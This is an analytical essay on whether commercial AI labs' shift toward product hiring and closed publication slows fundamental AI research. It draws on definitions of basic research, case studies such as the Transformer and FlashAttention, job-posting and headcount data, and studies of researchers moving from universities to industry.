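# Applied Work, Closed Publication and the Pace of AI Research

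## Kinds of AI research and the argument about them

Artificial intelligence researchers look for methods that let machines do tasks that used to need human intelligence, and try to explain why those methods work. Universities did most of this research until the early 2010s. Now companies that sell AI products employ many leading researchers and train nearly all the most capable models. These companies are hiring more people to build and sell products, and they disclose less about their methods than they did ten years ago. Some researchers argue that both changes slow fundamental progress in AI. Others answer that product revenue pays for larger research staffs, and that ideas still spread informally between rival firms.

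### From universities to frontier labs

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They used a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers called parameters. Technology companies then began recruiting from universities. Google bought the trio's small company in 2013, Facebook hired Yann LeCun of New York University the same year to set up a research lab, and Google bought the London start-up DeepMind in 2014. The companies offered better pay and more computers than universities did, and they let academics continue publishing, as the academics expected. OpenAI promised to encourage its researchers to publish when it began as a non-profit in December 2015. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, describes such corporate labs as imitations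 of the academic environment and cites an estimate that 70 percent of new doctorates in AI now go straight into industry.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Google, Meta and many start-ups were racing to sell language models, systems that learn to predict text. Companies had begun to share less about their models a little earlier, as Ruder describes in *Thoughts on the 2024 AI Job Market*. They gave away early language models such as Google's T5. They kept GPT-3 and PaLM on their own servers, but the papers on those models still described the design and training data in detail. The papers on GPT-4 and Gemini left out both. OpenAI and Google are both frontier labs, companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day.

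Researchers normally share a result as a paper. They post it as a preprint on arXiv, a free server, before peer review. They also submit it to a conference such as NeurIPS or ICML, where a few anonymous reviewers judge it over some months. Acceptance at a leading AI conference carries about as much weight as publication in a good biology journal. Company researchers usually need internal clearance before they post or submit a paper, and some labs impose embargoes.

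Frontier work also needs compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, falls roughly as C^−γ, where C is the training compute. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that this relation holds over many orders of magnitude and depends only weakly on the model's architecture. The exponent γ is small, so large increases in compute bring modest gains. If γ is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 percent. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens (word fragments) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. The best use of a fixed budget keeps D near 20 times N, so a model twice as large needs four times the compute. By that rule, a model with 12 billion parameters, which is small today, takes about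 1.7 × 10²² operations. Frontier runs are thousands of times larger, and few university groups can pay for one.

### What counts as fundamental

The standard definitions come from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook national statistical offices use to count spending on research and development. It divides that spending into three types. Basic research is done to gain new knowledge of the foundations of things "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research is also done to gain new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and produces some more, to make or improve a product. In the manual's examples from computing, studying the properties of general algorithms for handling large amounts of real-time data is basic research, studying the spammers' business to find ways to reduce spam is applied research,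 and a start-up turning researchers' code into marketing software is doing experimental development.

Taken literally, the definition of basic research would exclude almost everything an AI company does, since a company nearly always has some use in mind. The manual softens the definition with a category of "oriented basic research", which people do in the expectation that a broad base of knowledge will help with present or future problems. It also offers two rough tests for telling the types of research apart, based on how soon the results could be used and how wide a range of fields they could apply to.

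In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes replaced the single scale from basic to applied research with two yes-or-no questions, whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researcher has a use in mind. Niels Bohr sought only understanding in his work on the atom, Thomas Edison sought only use, and Louis Pasteur sought both. Stokes called work like Pasteur's "use-inspired basic research". Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, complains that most people who cite Stokes's four-quadrant diagram treat Pasteur's quadrant as the best, whereas Stokes did not rank the quadrants. Stokes was interested in how work in one quadrant influences work in another. Klahr gives the example of Edison's power networks, whose practical difficulties eventually led to abstract mathematics about the complexity of networks.

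In AI, fundamental research is better understood as work that seeks new methods or understanding of general use, whether or not a product prompted it. Applied research adapts known methods to a particular product or task. These definitions differ from the OECD's, which classify research by purpose, so that a new general method would count as applied if its inventor had a practical aim. Exploratory research is narrower than fundamental research. It is work on methods outside a company's main line of development, with a high chance of failure. A search for a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind current language models, is exploratory at a company whose products all depend on Transformers. An improvement to the Transformer can be fundamental without being exploratory.

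Whether research is fundamental, whether it is theoretical and whether it is published are separate questions. Theoretical work studies mathematically, or tries to explain, why methods succeed, while practical work builds systems and tests them. In universities, fundamental research also tends to be theoretical and published, which may be why people use "basic", "theoretical" and "published" almost as synonyms. The OECD manual says that the results of basic research usually appear in journals, but it does not require publication. A firm may keep its results secret and still count the work as research and development, so long as it records them for its own researchers. By contrast, in a 2024 exchange with Elon Musk that Houssard quotes, LeCun argued that research qualifies as science only if it is published in enough detail for others to check and reproduce it. That is a reasonable standard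 for science as a public institution, but it is less useful for measuring progress, because a secret method improves the model that uses it just as much as a published one.

Open publication means releasing a method in enough detail for outsiders to understand and build on it. A company releases open weights when it lets anyone download a trained model's parameters, whether or not it explains how it trained the model. Ruder points out that the makers of open models often keep the exact training data secret.

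### Four cases

The table sorts four well-known pieces of work, and one follow-up, by these distinctions.

| Work | New method or understanding of general use? | Mathematical or experimental? | Published? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Transformer (2017) | Yes, a method | Experimental | Yes, with the training recipe |
| A bound on generalisation (2025) | Yes, understanding | Mathematical, with measurements on real models | Yes |
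| FlashAttention (2022) | Yes, a method | Both | Yes, with code |
| Tuning of FlashAttention for one chip (2026) | Mostly no | Experimental | Yes |
| OpenAI's o1 reasoning model (2024) | Yes, a method | Experimental | Results, but not the recipe |

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer to improve machine translation. Earlier systems read a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before, so extra processors helped little. The Transformer handles all the words at once. For each word, it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It multiplies the word's query with every word's key to get a set of scores, then divides the scores by the square root of the key's length. It converts the results into weights that add up to one (softmax) and uses them to take a weighted average of the values.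 The larger version trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, which measures closeness to human translations.

"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, nearly all at Google, who settled most design choices by trial. They tried two ways of encoding word order, for example, and got nearly identical results. The paper contains little mathematics; a footnote shows why unscaled scores grow with the length of the key, but the authors only suspect that large scores hamper learning. The OECD's two tests give conflicting results for this work. Its use was close, since translation was already a product, but the method proved useful in almost every branch of AI. In Stokes's scheme, it belongs in Pasteur's quadrant. The paper is also about as open as a publication can be, giving the data, the learning-rate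 formula and the hours of training.

A bound on generalisation is a different sort of thing. A model may do well on its training text and worse on new text; the difference is the generalisation gap, and a bound is a proven ceiling on it. The first meaningful bounds for language models held only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text, as *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) recounts. Finzi and colleagues proved one that tightens as models grow. Its main ingredient is a complexity term,

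complexity ≈ (N/D) × b × ln 2,

where b is the number of bits that store each parameter. The intuition is that a model which fits into few bits per training token cannot have memorised much of the text. With one parameter per 20 tokens and three bits per parameter, the complexity is about 0.1. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the ceiling on the gap then comes to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), strictly for a slightly coarsened copy of the model. The training loss itself is around 2 nats, and random guessing would score nearly 11. So the guarantee is loose but far from empty. As models grow, N/D stays fixed while two smaller terms shrink: the variation of the loss from token to token, and the accuracy lost by storing parameters coarsely.

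The work of Finzi and colleagues does not directly produce a better model. They aimed at "high-level understanding rather than algorithmic intervention", and the work is fundamental because that understanding is general. It also depended on other people's openness, because the team needed more than a model's finished weights. They needed intermediate versions of the model and the exact text it had learned from, and found both in Pythia, a fully open family of models.

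*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combines proof and engineering. It sped up the Transformer's attention step without changing what it computes. A graphics processor has a large, slow memory and a very small, fast one. For a text of N tokens, the standard program writes an N × N table of scores to the slow memory and reads it back, which takes up most of the time. FlashAttention splits the inputs into blocks that fit into the fast memory. Each softmax weight depends on a whole row of scores, so the program keeps two running figures for each row, the largest score so far and a sum of exponentials, and rescales its partial answer as each block comes in. It doesn't store the full table, so it recomputes the scores when training needs them later.

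On one GPT-2 test, FlashAttention increased the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Dao and colleagues then proved that, with fast memory of size M and vectors of length d, FlashAttention needs on the order of N²d²/M accesses to slow memory, while the standard program needs on the order of Nd + N². They also proved that no exact method can improve on FlashAttention's order of growth across the whole range of memory sizes.

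Later work in this line is more closely tied to particular hardware. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the algorithm around newer chips on which some parts have sped up much more than others. The code was public months before the paper. By autumn, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) had raised average throughput on one Nvidia chip by a further 7.3 percent across 24 test cases. This second paper is mostly applied research, since it adapts a known method to one processor. Its three authors, two of whom work at Meta, published the work.

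OpenAI's o1 is the opposite case. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced a model that ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would have placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the mathematics olympiad. Having a model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, was already a public idea; Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces it to a paper of May 2022. OpenAI's advance was to train the model to use such steps well through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward signal strengthens what works. OpenAI's post gives little more detail about the method. Unsigned notes titled *OpenAI o1* list the reward, the mix of training data and the sampling policy among the details that OpenAI withheld. A company with a product to sell had developed a general method,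 and outsiders learned that it worked but not how to do it.

### Why job titles mislead

Counting job titles may not show how many people do fundamental research, because the duties attached to those titles overlap. By convention, a research scientist invents methods and writes papers, a research engineer builds the code and runs the large experiments, and an applied scientist brings models into products. In *The AI Roles Continuum*, Piskala (2026) reviewed job advertisements and hiring accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft and found overlapping duties at all six. One research scientist hired into an infrastructure group at Meta described a job much like that of a mid-level software engineer, while DeepMind advertised for research engineers to develop new algorithms. Piskala concedes that advertisements can be aspirational. They also do not record what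 people do once hired.

Anthropic's own pages support the same conclusion. *Research Engineer, Interpretability* is a job listing for an engineer to work out how trained models function, which is fundamental research. In July 2025 the company's careers page, *Join the team*, said that the boundary between research and engineering "has dissolved" and that both kinds of hire shared the title Member of Technical Staff. It also said that applicants still fell into two distinct groups by experience, so Anthropic interviewed them differently.

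That month Musk abolished the title "researcher" at xAI, calling it "a relic term from academia", as NDTV reported. A count by title would then have found no researchers at xAI. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a reply quoted in The Hans India's *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk's Plan to Merge Research* that a company risks "killing breakthrough innovation" if it judges researchers and engineers by the same criteria. He argued that breakthroughs need long horizons and few constraints from product development. His objection is about incentives, so it could hold whatever titles a company uses.

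### The argument in premises

LeCun's worry is one piece of a longer argument. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Companies hire a growing share of AI researchers for product work, which includes applied research, product engineering and go-to-market roles (jobs in selling a product or helping customers adopt it).
2. Companies withhold a growing share of their research results.
3. Less exploratory research yields fewer new methods.
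4. Outsiders miss the withheld results, or rediscover them at a cost.

Therefore fundamental capability progress is slower than it would have been.

Capability progress is growth in the range and difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can do. The argument's conclusion covers only "fundamental" progress, the part that comes from new methods and understanding rather than from spending more on compute. A related term, algorithmic progress, means improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute.

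Ruder, who had just joined the AI company Cohere, made many of these points in a 2024 essay. Ruder wrote that research had become more applied, publishing had become harder, and curiosity-driven work was difficult to justify beside projects with immediate effects on a product. Work on alternatives to the Transformer was losing priority. On secrecy, Ruder claimed only that it "may impede progress". But Ruder also noted that as models improved, questions that had been purely academic, such as how to teach a model to reason, began to matter to products. This gave companies a commercial reason to fund research on them. OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, later that year.

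Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. Premises 1 and 2 are about shares, but progress presumably depends more on amounts. If a lab grows from 100 researchers to 500 and the share doing fundamental work drops from 60 to 30 percent, the number doing it rises from 60 to 150. Premise 3 matters only if product hiring displaces exploration, and a company might instead hire salespeople and use the revenue they bring in to fund exploration. Premise 4 depends on how much of a lab's work leaks out. Economists use "spillover" for the benefit others get from research they did not pay for, and "follow-on innovation" for later inventions that build on an earlier one. Secrecy reduces both, but how much depends on how quickly rivals work out or overhear what a lab has done. Official statistics will not help much in measuring the cost of catching up, because the OECD manual excludes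 copying and reverse engineering from research and development.

The conclusion compares the actual world with one that nobody can observe. Neither rapid progress nor a slow year would settle whether it is true, since even rapid progress might have been faster. The available evidence is indirect, such as what happens to scientists when they move to a company or to a lab's output when its publication policy changes.

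The strength of the argument also depends a good deal on the alternative being considered. The argument looks fairly strong if the companies would have had the same revenue and compute but published more and left more of their researchers free to explore. If the commercial race had never begun, however, researchers would have shared more but had far less compute. If the race multiplied the compute available for research and training by ten, the methods lost to secrecy and product work would have had to make training about ten times as efficient to make up for the missing compute.

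## Has hiring moved from research to products?

The idea that AI companies are turning from research to products is more than three years older than ChatGPT. Six industry insiders told Kevin McLaughlin of The Information, a technology news site, that their companies had stopped building huge research teams and were hiring for engineering and product development instead. The newsletter The Batch summarized his story in *The AI Job Market Shifts*. The summary is undated, but the same issue, *AI Jobs in Flux, Robot Tanks, Deepfakes in DC, Psychosis Detection*, also covers a machine-learning conference and a congressional hearing on deepfakes, both held in June 2019.

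LeCun, one of the six, explained the change as a sign that the field was "maturing from academic and basic research, to niche applications, to wide deployment". LeCun said that companies spent far more on engineering and infrastructure as the tools improved. This makes sense, since a company has little use for product engineers until a method works well enough to sell.

A Google insider warned McLaughlin against reading too much into the slowdown. The large companies had been hiring researchers at a rate that could not last. Microsoft, for example, went from 5,000 to 8,000 between 2016 and 2017. Google's research was still growing, though more slowly, and the company was also moving some of its AI talent into product work. So the report is evidence that research teams grew more slowly, not that they shrank.

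### What followed the 2019 slowdown

Evidence from the wider job market was mixed over the next year. AI job openings had grown by 136 percent in the year to May 2017 and by 57.9 percent in the following year, and growth slowed again in 2019, according to figures from the job site Indeed in AIwire (2019). Searches for AI jobs fell by 14.5 percent, which Indeed said might mean there were more openings than qualified people. In December 2019, LinkedIn ranked AI specialist as the fastest-growing job in the United States by number of hires, according to Vanian's *This Year’s Hottest Job Involves Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In August 2020, during the pandemic, the Google engineer François Chollet wrote that somewhat fewer people were doing deep learning (work with many-layered neural networks) than six months earlier, the first such fall since at least 2010. He attributed the fall to cuts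 at smaller companies, in a post that appears in The Next Web's *AI job listings plummet as COVID-19 recession appears imminent* (2020).

AI progress did not slow down. OpenAI had already published GPT-3 by then, and ChatGPT followed two years later. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. LeCun was right that spending on engineering would grow, but much of what these companies now sell depends on research that nobody had done in 2019. The episode gives little support to the view that slower research hiring slows progress, but it does little to refute it either, since progress might otherwise have been even faster.

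### Open jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most direct recent evidence comes from the companies' careers pages. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs that frontier labs had open in early March 2026 and compared some categories with a year earlier. They did the work for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

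| Share of open roles | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go-to-market roles | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Part of these that helps customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

Go-to-market is now the largest category at both companies. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips were 3 percent of its total, so it must have had roughly 700 openings, including about 50 in research and 200 in go-to-market.

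These figures are weaker evidence about premise 1 than they seem, because the premise concerns what AI researchers do, and most salespeople would never have become AI researchers. In June 2026, McLaughlin and Laura Bratton reported in The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic were both recruiting enterprise salespeople from Salesforce, a business-software company. Hiring these salespeople uses money that could have paid researchers, but it doesn't take researchers away from research.

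The customer-adoption roles are more relevant because some of the people in them could have worked on the models instead. Forward deployed engineers, solutions architects and others in these roles help clients find uses for AI and build it into their businesses. Adoption roles account for six points of the increase in go-to-market roles at each company, which is less than half of the increase at Anthropic and more than half at OpenAI.

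Part of the increase is probably also because OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies. They have to build their own sales departments, and sales will make up a large share of their openings while they do. Google DeepMind advertises almost no sales jobs, because Google's existing sales staff sell its Gemini models.

A more basic problem is that the research figures describe a single moment. Everything other than go-to-market fell from 83 to 69 percent of Anthropic's openings. If every other category had shrunk in proportion, research would have gone from about 14 percent of openings to 12 at Anthropic, and from about 8 percent to 7 at OpenAI. But research's share may have fallen much further, or risen while engineering's fell. The number of research openings could also have risen while their share fell, if total openings grew enough.

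Openings are also a poor guide to hires. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. Some advertisements stay up for years, and in that time the employer may fill the job many times or never. In August, *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page from the job-board monitoring service FirstIn, listed an opening for a safety-training researcher that was 3.2 years old and one for an alignment researcher that was two years old.

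The time a job stays open also distorts the shares. The number of openings on a given day is roughly the number posted each month multiplied by the months each one stays up. Suppose a company posts 10 sales jobs and 10 research jobs a month, and takes one month to fill a sales job but three to fill a research job. On any given day its careers page will show about 10 sales jobs and 30 research jobs, although it hires equal numbers of each.

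Some of the most sought-after researchers are hired without applying through a careers page. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired more than 50 researchers and engineers for a new AI effort, including over 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google, though it also cut jobs in its older AI groups that year. One offer, which the researcher Andrew Tulloch declined, could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. Companies evidently still want top researchers, whatever share of their advertisements is for salespeople. But such offers are weak evidence of how many researchers they want, or of whether those researchers will be free to explore.

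### Counts of technical staff

Counting people avoids most of these problems. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that this workforce has been growing by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI, 152 percent at Anthropic and 27 percent at Google DeepMind. Over three years, those rates would multiply the staff by nearly 8 at OpenAI, 16 at Anthropic and 2 at DeepMind. DeepMind started from a much larger base, so its slower growth may still have added a lot of people.

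Some of the growth is movement between labs, which adds nobody to the field. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. But the ten companies also seem to be hiring from outside the group. Zeki found that hiring for these roles across the sector has grown by 23 percent a year since 2022. Even DeepMind, whose position has weakened most, hires about two people for each one who leaves, down from about 12 in 2023.

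Zeki left out customer-facing staff, managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, so the sales boom cannot explain the increase. Its data is therefore good evidence against the idea that the labs have stopped building technical teams in order to hire salespeople. But Zeki counted machine-learning engineers and applied scientists along with research scientists, as well as everyone with the catch-all title "member of technical staff". Someone who invents a training method and someone who makes a chatbot respond faster may both be in the total, so the data can't show whether people within the technical teams have moved from fundamental to applied research.

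### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to register its shares for sale to the public. According to the account of the filing in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, an increase of about 5.6 times in 21 months.

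If Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew at Zeki's estimate of 152 percent a year, they would have multiplied by about 5.0 over the same 21 months, slightly less than the company as a whole. If technical staff made up 60 percent of Anthropic at the end of 2024, for example, they would make up about 54 percent now. This small fall in the share could easily be an artefact, because Zeki's growth rate is an average that may cover a longer period and the two sources count people differently. Those differences are much less likely to explain the fivefold growth in numbers.

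The spending figures are less helpful. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives the main costs for the first half of 2026:

| Cost | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion |
| Personnel | $3.15 billion |
| All operating expenses | about $17 billion |

The second and third lines do not separate what Anthropic spends on selling from what it spends on research. Personnel costs presumably cover salespeople as well as researchers. They also rose by 486 percent in a year, largely because of a $1.9 billion increase in share-based pay, whose cost depends on the company's valuation as well as on how many people it employs. Cash pay rose by only $510 million. Computing, which accounts for more than half of the total, includes the chips used to train and test new models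 as well as those used to answer customers' questions. For the argument about fundamental research, knowing how that $8.95 billion was divided would be more informative than any count of job advertisements.

Many software companies publish a separate line for research and development, but such a line would only partly solve the problem because it usually includes the engineers who build and improve products. In the OECD's terms, it mixes research with experimental development, so a company could double its spending on research and development without funding any more fundamental research.

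### When the share falls and the number rises

Take an invented company that quadruples its staff in two years.

| Invented company | Start | Two years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | 400 | 800 |
| Product engineers | 400 | 1,600 |
| Sales and support staff | 200 | 1,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Research share | 40% | 20% |

The research share has halved while the number of researchers has doubled. If nobody left, the company hired 3,000 people, of whom 400, or 13 percent, were researchers. An outsider reading its job advertisements over those two years would have correctly concluded that it mostly wanted salespeople and product engineers, but would have been wrong to infer that it was doing less research.

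When a company's staff grows, its number of researchers falls only if the research share shrinks by a larger factor than the staff grew. Anthropic's staff has grown by a factor of about 5.6 since the end of 2024, so a research share of 50 percent would have had to fall below 9 percent for the number of researchers to decline. That is possible, but it would be hard to reconcile with Zeki's count.

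The number of researchers can mislead too. Suppose 300 of the invented company's original 400 researchers did fundamental research, but only 250 of the later 800 do, because managers have moved the rest to products. The company now has twice as many researchers but does less fundamental research. Neither Zeki's count nor Anthropic's headcount would show such a change.

The relevant figure depends on the version of the argument. The claim that companies do less fundamental research than they used to requires that fewer people are doing it, or at least that they have less compute and time for it. The job advertisements don't show either decline. The growth in technical staff makes a decline less likely but, for the reason just given, does not rule it out.

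The claim that product teams now set a company's priorities depends on researchers' share of the staff. In the invented company, that share fell from two-fifths to one-fifth, and researchers may find it harder to win an argument about who gets the next batch of chips. This version of the argument is plausible, and the growth of go-to-market hiring fits it. But headcount is a crude measure of influence. A few hundred researchers may control most of a company's compute if its executives believe the next model will decide whether the company survives.

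Another version of the claim is that the labs have drawn people into product work who would otherwise have done fundamental research elsewhere. This version is the closest to premise 1 as stated, but neither the share nor the number of fundamental researchers inside one company can test it. A lab might double its fundamental research staff while hiring even more researchers away from universities to work on products, leaving the field with fewer fundamental researchers overall. Testing this version would require following individual researchers from job to job and looking at what they worked on in each.

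So premise 1 is true in a loose sense, since a growing part of hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic is for selling and deploying products. These counts don't show whether a growing share of AI *researchers* do product work. I would not be surprised if that were true, given Ruder's account of how research changed, but the usual evidence for it is about salespeople.

### Theorists and junior researchers

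None of these counts has a category for theory. Denain and Hutcheson treat research as a single group. Nolan breaks down Zeki's data for DeepMind by field, such as language models, computer vision and robotics, and a theorist could belong to any of them. Indeed's 2019 figures covered openings for AI work in general. These sources therefore provide no good measure of whether demand for theoretical machine learning has risen or fallen. A useful measure would count the jobs at companies and universities that require mathematical work on learning, over several years.

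The remaining evidence is indirect. Ruder listed the skills that a large language-model project needed in 2024, including data processing, fine-tuning, evaluation, infrastructure and strong software engineering. Optimisation was the item closest to theory. Ruder also advised academics to look for unexplored directions, many of which need little compute. Much theoretical work fits that description, so universities can still afford to employ theorists if companies do want fewer of them. But this is one researcher's view of the job market, and a theorist looking for work might have described it differently.

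The evidence about junior researchers' tasks is better than the evidence about their jobs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, write code faster and run more experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

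Supervisors typically give newcomers well-defined tasks that take a few days, so a lab with a system that can do them might hire fewer newcomers. It might also hire more. If a junior researcher with a team of agents can run ten experiments in the time that one used to take, each additional hire is worth more, as long as the lab has enough compute for the experiments and the newcomer has enough judgement to choose them. OpenAI's measurements cover how its current researchers work and do not show which effect is larger. Zeki's count does not show this either, because it leaves out interns, and the growth rates Nolan reports do not distinguish new graduates from veterans.

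In 2024, Ruder thought that joining a start-up had become a serious alternative to a doctorate, because newcomers could learn methods such as preference tuning (training a model on people's choices between answers) much faster on the job. That route depends on companies having work that a beginner can do. If agents take over most of that work, beginners may need to arrive with the research judgement that Ruder thought a doctorate taught better.

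Automation also makes headcount a worse measure of research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company with that plan could do more research with fewer researchers by spending money on compute instead of salaries.

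## What researchers produce after they leave universities for companies

In 2026, economists published two studies that track individual researchers from job to job, which counts of advertisements or staff cannot do. Both studies had data on papers, and the first also had data on patents and pay, but neither had data on what people worked on inside a company.

### Who left, and for what pay

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links a database of academic papers to US Census Bureau records of employment and earnings from 2001 to 2021. It identifies 42,000 AI researchers, defined as people who had published more in AI or a neighbouring field such as computer vision than in any other field. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

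"Industry" in this study means any employer outside higher education, so it includes hospitals and banks as well as Google. People remain in the data after they stop publishing, so the 68 percent includes someone who wrote two machine-learning papers as a student and now manages a sales team. The number of these researchers at universities grew from about 3,800 at the start of the period to 12,000 at the end, while the number in industry grew from 3,500 to 22,500.

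The pay gap widened most at the top. The table shows what a researcher needed to earn to be in the top 1 percent of each sector, in 2015 dollars.

| Sector | 2001 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | about $1.5 million |

The true pay gap is probably larger, because the industry figures leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains. Many scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to choose their own problems, but by 2021 a leading AI researcher who did so was giving up a lot of money.

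Young researchers were the most likely to leave. In 2021, 6.6 percent of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, up from 4.4 percent in 2010 and about six times the rate for older colleagues. About 70 percent of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years. After 2017, the growth in young researchers' departures came from moves to companies with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history. Part of that growth may reflect Google reaching the 20-year threshold in 2018.

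### Papers and patents after a move

To estimate how leaving affects a researcher's output, Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics who moved between universities. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, which makes the comparison fairer than one with people who stayed put. They matched people by field, age and year, and counted a move only if the person then stayed in the new sector. Their baseline is two calendar years before the move, and they excluded the final year because people looking for a new job may neglect the old one.

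Each figure in the last column is the change three years after the move among researchers who left for industry, relative to the change among those who moved between universities.

| Outcome | Leavers' level before the move | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers per year | 2.09 | 65% fewer |
| Chance of publishing a paper in a given year | 65% | 30 points lower |
| Patents per year | 0.06 | 530% more |
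| Chance of a patent in a given year | 4% | 6 points higher |
| Earnings | not comparable | 63% higher |

Patents rise by a large multiple, but from close to zero. If output in the comparison group had stayed level, a typical researcher who left would have gone from 2.09 papers a year to about 0.74, and from 0.06 patents a year to about 0.38, losing roughly four papers for each patent gained. The patent estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 18 times the earlier rate. The interval for papers is a fall of 57 to 71 percent.

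Akcigit and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift from open science to proprietary innovation. That seems right about ownership, but a patent is also a public document that has to describe the invention. Outsiders can therefore learn something from the patents, though less than they would have learned from the lost papers.

Publishing was down 25 percent in the year of the move, 49 percent after one year, 59 percent after two and 65 percent after three. This gradual decline would be expected if researchers arrive with unfinished university papers and then start fewer new ones.

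It is unclear how much of the fall the new job caused. Before the move, the leavers published 2.09 papers a year and the comparison group 3.39, so the two groups already differed. Their output had followed similar trends, which makes the comparison more credible, but a researcher who is losing interest in academic work may still decide to leave and to stop writing papers at the same time. Industry is also defined broadly, so it includes moves unrelated to secrecy at frontier labs, such as a computer scientist leaving to run data systems for a hospital and publishing less as a result.

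### How a conference paper leads to a company job

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, looked at a narrower set of employers. They matched about 150,000 people who had published at major computer science conferences with the career histories in their online professional profiles. Their "top firms" are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. Three years after finishing a doctorate, 5 percent of the 2005 graduates worked at one of these six companies and 26 percent were on the tenure track, which can lead to a permanent professorship. For the 2020 graduates, the figures were 11 and 15 percent.

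Researchers with AI papers were more likely to join the six companies, but this alone does not show that companies hire people because of their papers. People who already want a company job may instead choose to work on AI for that reason. Ideally, one would test this by publishing papers at random. As a rough substitute, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that releases every submission, accepted or rejected, along with its referee reports and decision.

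ICLR's referees score papers from 1 to 10, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold. ICLR rejected most papers with an average below 5 and accepted more than 80 percent of those above 6.5. Between those scores, the decision depended a lot on which editor handled the paper. Some rejected authors had therefore written papers about as good as the accepted ones, and Miserocchi and colleagues used these authors for comparison.

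The study covered about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and did not yet work at a top firm. For each person, the team estimated p, the probability of acceptance given the paper's scores, its number of authors, and the person's age, education, publications and past jobs. Each accepted author had a weight of 1 and each rejected author a weight of p/(1 − p), so a rejected author with an 80 percent chance of acceptance had a weight of 4, and one with a 20 percent chance had a weight of 0.25. The team chose the probabilities so that the two groups had the same average characteristics after weighting. Before weighting, the score that a paper's referees gave most often averaged 6.3 for accepted authors and 4.0 for rejected ones. Afterwards, it averaged 6.3 for both.

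Acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by 2.9 percentage points in the following year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, reaching 9.4 points by the third year. In that group, men had the lasting gain, while women became more likely to get a tenure-track post.

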